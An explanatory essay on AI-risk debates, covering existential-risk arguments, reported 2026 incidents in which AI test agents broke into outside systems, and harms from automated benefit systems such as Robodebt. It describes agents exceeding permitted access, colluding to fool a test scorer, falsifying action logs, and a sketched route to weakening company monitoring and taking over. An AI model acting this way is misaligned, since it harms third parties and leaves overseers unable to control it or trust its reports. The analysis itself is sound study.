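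The same rule affects how much each side has to prove. Criminal courts demand more of the prosecution than of the defence because convicting an innocent person is such a serious error. Price thinks wrongly dismissing an extinction risk is far worse than wrongly worrying about one, so people who dismiss one need a much stronger case than people who raise it. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. Price criticizes them on the grounds that they could not have had the expertise to be so certain.

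In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard calls this style of reasoning absurd, because if extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs any benefit, and every innovation carries some tiny chance of an unimagined catastrophe. Price considers a similar objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that a tiny probability of enormous harm could justify almost any demand. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, and that some of the field's leading scientists are raising the alarm.

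So Price's argument depends on treating those estimates as expert judgment, and Vermeer denies that they are. Price points out that risk managers often have to use imprecise judgments, and that nobody had run large trials on the *Challenger* either. But the engineers who warned about the shuttle had worked on the part that failed, while nobody has yet built the kind of system that Hubinger fears. The rule gives a good reason to investigate the risk seriously, but it does not settle how much to spend on it or which laws to pass.

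### The summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July gave both sides a more concrete case to argue about. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the attack independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate with one another, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

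The models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the answers, although *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in late July that they had wanted to steal them. Many of the models had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and they believed the scorer would check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, so days of hacking gained them nothing.

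Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small, successful falsifications. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool the scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same records.

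OpenAI described some agents that saw the hacking as unethical and left. Another recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face and paused, but continued when a different agent told it to go ahead.

OpenAI's own decisions contributed to this. The company left off many of its usual safeguards and did not run its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning on these tests. In late May, a team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

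Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test gave it to them, and they mostly mistook the real companies for part of the exercise. One model kept going in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security weakness after the testing company Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access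 and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and no company wants to slow down alone and fall behind its rivals.

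Coxon's resignation six weeks later took the warning to a far larger audience. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on the first stage of training models, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger seriously, while people at Anthropic had but believed they must build powerful AI first because nobody else would act responsibly. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both said current models could not cause extinction. Coxon also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.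 He worried about what the pressure to win would do later.

### How far the incidents support the argument

The summer's incidents make the first two steps of the argument much stronger. OpenAI's agents pursued a result for days and changed their approach whenever something blocked them. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that training had then reinforced it, though nobody at the company wanted this. Anthropic's incidents add less support, because the company found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal and regards them as closer to an operational failure.

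The evidence for the third step is partial. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But the agents sought access mostly to pass a test, which is very different from trying to stay in control of a company or a country.

The agents failed at the fourth step, keeping power. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests once it traced its own security alerts to the agents. Schmidt was half right, because people did turn the system off, but they took a long time to notice what it was doing.

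Some of these findings are provisional. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to analyse it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, which left out the earlier activity during training and the later intrusion into its own systems.

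Cotra went further in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. This is an impression, and there is no scale to check it against. Her account of what would still have to happen is more useful. Agents might first hide a lasting operation inside an AI company, which she thought they would probably be able to do within six months. They could then draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while its staff handed over more and more of the work. By the time the agents controlled the company, governments and armed forces might also depend on its systems. She acknowledged that the agents in July were not pursuing a long-term plan of this kind.

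### Who gains from the warning

Some critics see the warnings as marketing. The linguist Emily Bender called them hype in 2023, and the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the extinction claims unsubstantiated and says they distract from regulators who no longer function. Others suspect a political motive. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would suit it, a strategy known as regulatory capture.

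The theory that the warnings are marketing fits Coxon badly. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* asks how an employee who attacks his company on the way out could be advertising it, and notes that outsiders uncovered many of the summer's incidents. If the warnings are marketing, they are not working on the public. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Investors may react differently, since they have kept funding AI companies' losses despite years of dark warnings.

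OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold after the attack, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a leaked draft prospectus for its share sale, the Los Angeles Times reported. But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes.

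The charge about regulation is harder to dismiss. A slowdown would bind the leading companies first, but it could also preserve their lead, and they know more than anyone else about which rules they could tolerate. This is a reason to look closely at the rules they propose, but not to think the danger is imaginary, because a company can profit from a true warning. People who distrust the companies can give more weight to the METR and Redwood investigation, which OpenAI did not pay for, although it provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

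Bode also attacks a claim that is not part of the argument. He describes Coxon as predicting that software will gain "full human-level awareness", and answers that no evidence supports this. Coxon warned about systems that could "hack anything" and acquire power and resources. Bode mocks this worry but shares part of it, since he accepts that automated hacking has become faster and more frightening.

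### How far there is to go

The remaining objection is that today's evidence is a long way from a takeover. Steven Greenhut makes it in *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), a column for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He finds it unclear how AI agents would bring about doomsday, so he asked one for suggestions. It listed lethal pathogens, attacks on infrastructure, a nuclear launch, and manipulating people into destroying each other. He also cites a British group's count of 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system. In his example from that count, a system faked messages from its user to make it look as if the user had agreed to something, which is dishonest but far from doomsday.

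Coxon and Hubinger would agree with much of this, since their fears are about future systems. They worry about the speed of change, and about AI systems that could improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Greenhut also argues that legislators cannot control systems that even their makers don't understand. That is a reasonable doubt about regulation, but it makes the systems sound more dangerous.

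Cotra fears that the next group of agents will hide its tracks better, so July's clear warning might be the last. If so, waiting for proof would be a mistake. But a critic can fairly object that the warning is then very hard to refute, because a quiet year would fit it as well as an alarming one. Defenders would be more persuasive if they said what evidence would change their minds. Such evidence might come from models like Anthropic's newest, the only one of the three that stopped when it realised its target was real. If more capable models kept behaving better in this way, even when they had no reason to think anyone was watching, that would count against the second step of the argument. Anthropic warns, however, that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

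## The view that fallible automation is the neglected danger

Other writers think both sides of the takeover debate are focused on the wrong systems. They worry about fallible automation, such as a program that wrongly flags a benefits claimant for fraud. An error like that can lead to someone losing their home, even if the program has no goals of its own and very little intelligence.

### Error, scale and appeal

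Proponents of this view argue that an ordinary error does great harm when an institution applies it at scale, staff defer to it and the people affected cannot appeal. A clerk who misunderstands a rule harms the people whose files she handles, and a claimant she turns away may do better with the next clerk. A program with the same error rejects everyone in that position, every time. Staff could catch the error, but they are less likely to look for it if they assume the computer has already checked. Claimants usually know the facts best, but they can correct the record only if the office explains its decision and someone there has the power to change it.

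Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender made a well-known version of this case in their 2024 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples include wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They want policymakers to study the effects of delegating authority to automated systems, including the loss of power among the poor and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

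Hanna and Bender also claim that language models cannot reason, and compare them to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. That claim is much harder to believe now. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a paper mostly about elementary mistakes, lists among AI's recent achievements a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked progress on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about how fluids move. But the case against delegating authority doesn't depend on models being unable to reason, because a system that can reason can still be wrong about a tenant.

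### Systems that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that critics of AI often accept the seller's claim that a product works. For example, people debate whether facial recognition invades privacy before they ask whether it recognises faces. New York's transport authority went ahead with its facial recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%. Raji and colleagues think people should first ask whether a product works, because one that doesn't has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks.

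They took 283 cases from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, choosing those in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm between 2012 and 2021. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- Some tasks are impossible, such as detecting criminality from a person's face.
- Some systems have faults in their design or construction, or lack safety features.
- Some fail after deployment, when they meet unfamiliar conditions, attackers or uses that nobody expected.
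- Some sellers exaggerate or invent what a product can do.

Better engineering would help with the second and third groups, but no amount of data will enable software to detect criminality from a face. Describing the software honestly would have prevented many of the failures in the last group without any change to the software itself. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted this classification and warned about misleading advertising and overreliance.

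The cases come from a list that journalists helped compile, so they show how systems fail but not how often. Raji and colleagues also called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", arguing that a system has to work at all before it can work too well. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a system can be faulty and dangerously capable at the same time. OpenAI's agents were capable enough to break into another company, and they did so because they misunderstood how their test worked.

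Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, suspects that talk of superintelligence makes people defer to AI even more. People who hear that AI will soon outthink them may trust today's brittle systems with decisions those systems cannot handle. The claim is plausible, but he bases it on his experience of conferences and policy discussions and doesn't measure the effect.

### A million benefit claims

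An automated system can judge most people correctly even when most of the people it accuses are innocent. Suppose a government receives 1,000,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and its system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
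| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The system flags 58,500 people, and 49,500 of them, or 85%, are honest. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 5% of them produces more flags than there are frauds. The seller could still truthfully advertise that the system catches nine frauds in ten and clears 95% of honest people. For even half of the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of honest claims.

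Fallible automation is also a problem in hospitals. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* discusses a 2026 trial of a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The new version was good at ranking patients by risk, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct.

The harm from false alarms depends largely on what the institution does after an alert. A low rate of correct alerts can be acceptable if a false alarm takes a nurse five minutes at a patient's bedside, but not if each alert stops someone's rent money, even though the software could be equally accurate in both cases.

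### What automation bias adds

Most agencies would say that a person checks the flags. Suppose reviewers in the benefits office uphold every correct flag but overturn only a fifth of the wrong ones. They clear 9,900 honest people and leave 39,600 accused. More careful reviewers who overturned nine in ten would leave 4,950. In this example, deference to the system leaves 34,650 more people wrongly accused. Those people may also find it harder to appeal, because the office can say that a member of staff looked at the case.

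Experiments have found automation bias among both novices and professionals. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to mention an event, students who had its help responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. In Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 46%.

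These figures don't transfer directly to a benefits office, where a low rate of overturned flags may have other causes. A reviewer who has three minutes for each file and must give her manager a written reason whenever she clears someone will uphold most flags even if she distrusts the computer. The nurse who had to check two hundred changes in the cancelled-treatment case was in the same position.

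People can also ignore a machine too readily. *The Adoption Gap* describes clinicians who acknowledge alerts only to dismiss them. Frequent false alarms can teach staff to ignore the real ones, which harms different people than trusting the machine too much does.

### Three official investigations

Using partly automated processes, governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States have wrongly accused large numbers of people of owing money or cheating.

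Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It took the annual income in the tax records of people on benefits, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. It treated the difference as evidence of a debt. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging gives her A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income the whole time she was on benefits.

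Staff had previously checked such differences, sometimes by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, claimants had to prove that they owed nothing, which could mean finding payslips from years before. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It also found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that cast doubt on the method.

The Dutch tax authority reclaimed entire childcare benefits over small mistakes. A parent who couldn't document a minor part of her own contribution might have to repay a full year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should check, and the Dutch data protection regulator found that it had unlawfully included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen among the model's inputs. Many other families came under suspicion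 through investigations of whole childcare agencies, which didn't involve the model. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority.

In 2013, Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The agency sent questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the sum in dispute. Raji and colleagues describe the case of Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him.

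The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. The computer had made 40,195 of them without staff involvement, and 85% of those were wrong. Of the findings in which staff had taken some part, 44% were wrong. This suggests that human involvement helped but was a poor safeguard, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

The Federal Court of Australia, the Dutch government and the Michigan agency are the main sources of the figures below.

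| System | People affected | Institutional choice most at fault | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people, for debts of at least A$1.76 billion | Averaging income without checking it, and making claimants disprove the debt | Refunds, cancelled debts, A$112 million in a first settlement and A$475 million more agreed in 2025 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | Demanding full repayment for small errors | At least €30,000 for each parent, and cancelled debts |
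| MiDAS | About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud | Letting a computer find fraud with no person checking | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |

The Dutch government also resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In all three countries, people waited years for redress.

These systems used very little AI. Robodebt's central error was a simple division that spread people's earnings evenly over time, and lawsuits accused MiDAS, which mostly applied fixed rules, of doing much the same. Only the Dutch authority used a model that learned from data. It used the model to choose files for checking, while people enforced the repayment rule. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that many "AI" systems in public agencies are simple models built on hand-written rules.

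The simplicity of these systems strengthens the argument about institutions. If simple division can do this much damage, then scale, deference and the lack of a way to appeal must account for most of it. But that simplicity also weakens the cases as evidence about AI. They cannot show that modern AI makes such scandals more likely, and a law that applied only to machine learning would not have covered Robodebt. A critic could reasonably call them failures of welfare policy that happened to involve a computer. They matter to the debate on AI risk mainly as a record of what agencies did when automation was crude and its mistakes were easy to explain.

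### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, place errors like these within a broader view of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

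Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their argument on a comparison with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came some forty years later, after they had redesigned factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path, from new methods to products, then to adoption, and finally to changes in how organisations work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That gives organisations and lawmakers many chances to step in.

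They therefore hold developers and the organisations that use AI mainly responsible for preventing accidents. They have little faith in requiring a person to approve every decision, because the person either becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a cheaper, less safe system. They prefer audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs and actions that staff can reverse. They also rank bias, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance above takeover, which they call speculative. In their view, a system that misread instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

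Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to prevent many accidents, with regulation filling the gaps. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety record and led the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But people on benefits cannot switch to another government the way passengers can switch to another taxi. Agencies expected to save money from Robodebt and MiDAS, while the errors harmed claimants. Regulation could not easily fill this gap, since the state was running the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets fail when it is hard to trace a harm to a product, as with social media, and wrongful benefit decisions seem closer to that case.

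The attack on Hugging Face is also awkward for people who hold this view, because it happened during testing. A company that assumes risk begins at deployment will be too relaxed about what its agents can access before then.

Their later writing narrows some of these claims. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they separate deliberate misuse from slow economic change, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt. They still prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to restrictions on what companies may release. But they admit that resilience needs competent everyday government, which they think the United States often lacks. This is a serious problem for their remedy, because the three benefit scandals were also failures of everyday government.

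In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference that July, Narayanan argued for keeping the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that an AI agent can for now have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, high-stakes and automated. A general chatbot that ruled on benefit claims without supervision would have all three. But following the rule is not enough to make a system safe. Robodebt would have passed because it was high-stakes and automated but not general-purpose.

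The word "normal" is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it does not mean mundane, and that they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" if it had conveyed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with them about unreliable systems and slow adoption but argues that they understate how far AI could change human life. Watters (2026) also rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for educators, but as a critic of AI in education.

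### How often current systems are wrong

Recent tests show that systems can be very capable and still unreliable. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right repeatedly, across close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Much of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time, but errors would accumulate in the same way at an agency that processes millions of files. The questions were also chosen because a failure on them would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved vision, so the results are weaker evidence of how reliably models would read a benefit claim.

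*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at 70% of its tasks and always fail at the rest, so an employer can give it the tasks it is good at. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which is much harder to manage. To tell these apart, the researchers ran each task five times and gave it a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, then averaged the scores over all the tasks. The predictable agent scores 1 and the unpredictable one scores 0.16.

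They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose sharply, but by Narayanan's account overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Newer models were better at judging how confident to be and broke fewer rules, but they remained inconsistent, and many were still sensitive to how a request was worded. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, a discouraging result for anyone who wants to automate benefits. However, two sets of tasks are a narrow sample, and companies have since replaced the newest models in the study.

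Cheaper models can be far worse than the best ones, so an agency that reads about the best model and buys a cheap one may get much worse results than it expects. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), four leading models solved all 52 standard engineering problems, while the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 13. On a harder set of 25 problems, scores ranged from 0 to 25.

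### What better models would change

Rapid progress weakens the claim that AI does not work. Many of the engineering failures that Raji and colleagues collected would be less likely with current systems, and some automation is already safer than the people it replaces. According to *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026), Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo spent over a decade reaching this safety record, starting with safety drivers in sunny suburbs with simple street grids. Crashes are also much easier to notice than wrong decisions on claims, which leave no sign of error when the claimant gives up.

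But people may also defer more to a better model and use it more widely. Suppose a new system wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest claims, a tenth of the earlier rate, and still catches 90% of the fraud. On the same million claims, it flags 4,950 honest people, and nearly two-thirds of its flags are correct. Because of these results, the government extends the system to ten million claims, which brings the number of honest people flagged back to 49,500. Reviewers, who now mostly see correct flags, stop looking closely and overturn only one wrong flag in twenty. The better system leaves 47,025 honest people accused, compared with 39,600 under the old one.

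An individual claimant is still much safer. The new system wrongs about one honest claimant in 210, compared with one in 25 under the old system. It would also be an improvement on human clerks if they had wrongly rejected 1% of honest claims. Progress does not have to increase the total harm. It does in this example because the government expanded the system faster than its accuracy improved and the reviewers checked less carefully. Both are plausible, but nobody has shown that they are typical.

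Employers may also lay off the people who would have noticed the errors. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* warns that executives will mistake fluent language for dependable work and dismiss staff before anyone has shown that AI can replace them. Skorburg thinks AI's unreliability currently protects people from a takeover, and worries more about what happens when systems become dependable enough for institutions to reorganize their work around them.

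Better AI could also help the accused. Narayanan said that AI has made lawsuits much easier to file. A claimant who cannot afford a lawyer could use the same tools to find the relevant rule and write an appeal. That would have helped many people in Michigan, as long as someone at the agency had the time and authority to read their appeals.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for systems that act alone than for those that assist a person. They point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement. The lower standard for assistants depends on the person actually checking their work. An agency could measure this by adding files with known errors to its reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

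## The view that present harms and catastrophe are connected

Some writers are concerned about both everyday harms from AI, such as wrongful benefit decisions, and the end of civilisation. A few argue that everyday harms could add up to a catastrophe. Others argue only that the same research and laws would help against both, which could be true even if no everyday harm ever led to anything worse.

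### Many small harms and one shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, usually caused by one superintelligent system. In the standard example, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's factories and power grids to do so. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken the ability to recover, until a shock that society would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

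In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have ruined public debate, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She calls this "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement).

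Modest harms could greatly raise the risk of catastrophe by weakening several safeguards at once. Suppose a country can recover from a huge blackout as long as it has at least one of backup power, public trust in official instructions or help from abroad. If each of these fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail in 1 blackout in 1,000. If years of hacking, disinformation and trade disputes raise each figure to 30%, all three fail in 27 blackouts in 1,000, so tripling each safeguard's failure rate makes collapse 27 times as likely. The risk is higher still if one failure makes the others more likely, as Kasirzadeh expects.

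By the same reasoning, a harm that does not weaken any of the safeguards does not raise the risk of collapse. For example, a misread mammogram can kill a patient without making her country less able to survive a blackout. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications, but she leaves open how to tell which ones do.

The weakest part of Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little support to the claim that the damage would last forever.

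### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how catastrophe could happen without a shock or a disobedient AI. Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that a more important reason is that these institutions can't run without people.

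In the United States, pay for work accounts for about 60% of national income, and consumer spending for about 70%. People earn and spend most of the money, so companies mostly make things that people want. Governments need workers to tax, officials to carry out policy and soldiers who will obey orders, so even a dictator can't safely antagonise everyone. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

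AI could weaken this dependence everywhere. A company whose rivals replace their staff with cheaper AI has to do the same or lose business. As wages shrink, people lose influence as customers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or give them a say, and automated police would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies that profit from these changes can spend the money lobbying for more of them. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. People might grow richer for a while, but they would gradually lose any means of changing course, and AI operations might eventually outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe because they think it would be permanent.

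The treatment of retired people is a problem for this argument. They do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote. Robodebt's victims had little economic power either, and a court and a royal commission eventually took their side. Votes and courts can apparently protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those governments still depended on workers in general, and that there has not yet been a state that needs almost none of its people.

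Robodebt also illustrates their warning about the obvious remedy for lost wages, which is for governments to tax AI companies and share out the money. Most people would then depend on a benefits agency, as Robodebt's victims did, and the state would have economic power over its citizens instead of the other way round.

### Avalanches, whimpers and bangs

Other writers had already made parts of this case. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that people who sort harms into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm. They proposed a third category, structural risk, which comes from the incentives and pressures people act under. Shah and colleagues later used a similar category.

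Their main example is an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Other engineers under the same pressure might have done the same.

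Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. The comparison draws attention to causes that an accident report could miss. But because nobody is to blame for a steep slope, it also makes it easier to excuse people, such as whoever at Uber decided to switch off the brake. The category of structural risk is also loose. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that it "would have vague boundaries" if it means risks where structural causes are especially important.

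In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of control, which he called "going out with a whimper". AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals that they can't, such as preventing crime. Software that learns by trial and error may end up discouraging complaints because that is the easiest way to improve the figures. Institutions then drift away from their purposes while their statistics improve, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

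In the second half of Christiano's post, training also produces systems that seek influence. They behave well for as long as this gains them more responsibility, then stop cooperating during a war or disaster, when people can no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. The "whimper" makes this "bang" more dangerous, because by then people have handed much of their police, bureaucracy and armed forces over to machines. Christiano's account offers the clearest link between fallible automation and takeover. An agency that lets software make unchecked decisions gives power to a faulty program today, and could give it to a misaligned one later. But this leads to takeover only if training produces influence-seeking systems, and Christiano said he didn't know how often it would.

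### Work that helps with both

Researchers can cooperate without accepting any of these scenarios. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that people worried about the distant future should care about today's problems because the policies, research directions and collaborations formed around them could affect later outcomes. People working on today's problems could also use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) had already urged the two sides to stop arguing about which kind of AI deserved attention.

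*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the conflict. "Long-term" can mean that the AI is more advanced, or that its effects are further away, less certain or more extreme. Today's software could entrench inequality for generations, so it could be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. People who use the labels loosely can also misunderstand each other. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superintelligence, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on when it would arrive. Some of the disagreement is real, though, and clearer labels won't settle it. For example, Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that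 nobody knows enough to do useful work on it yet.

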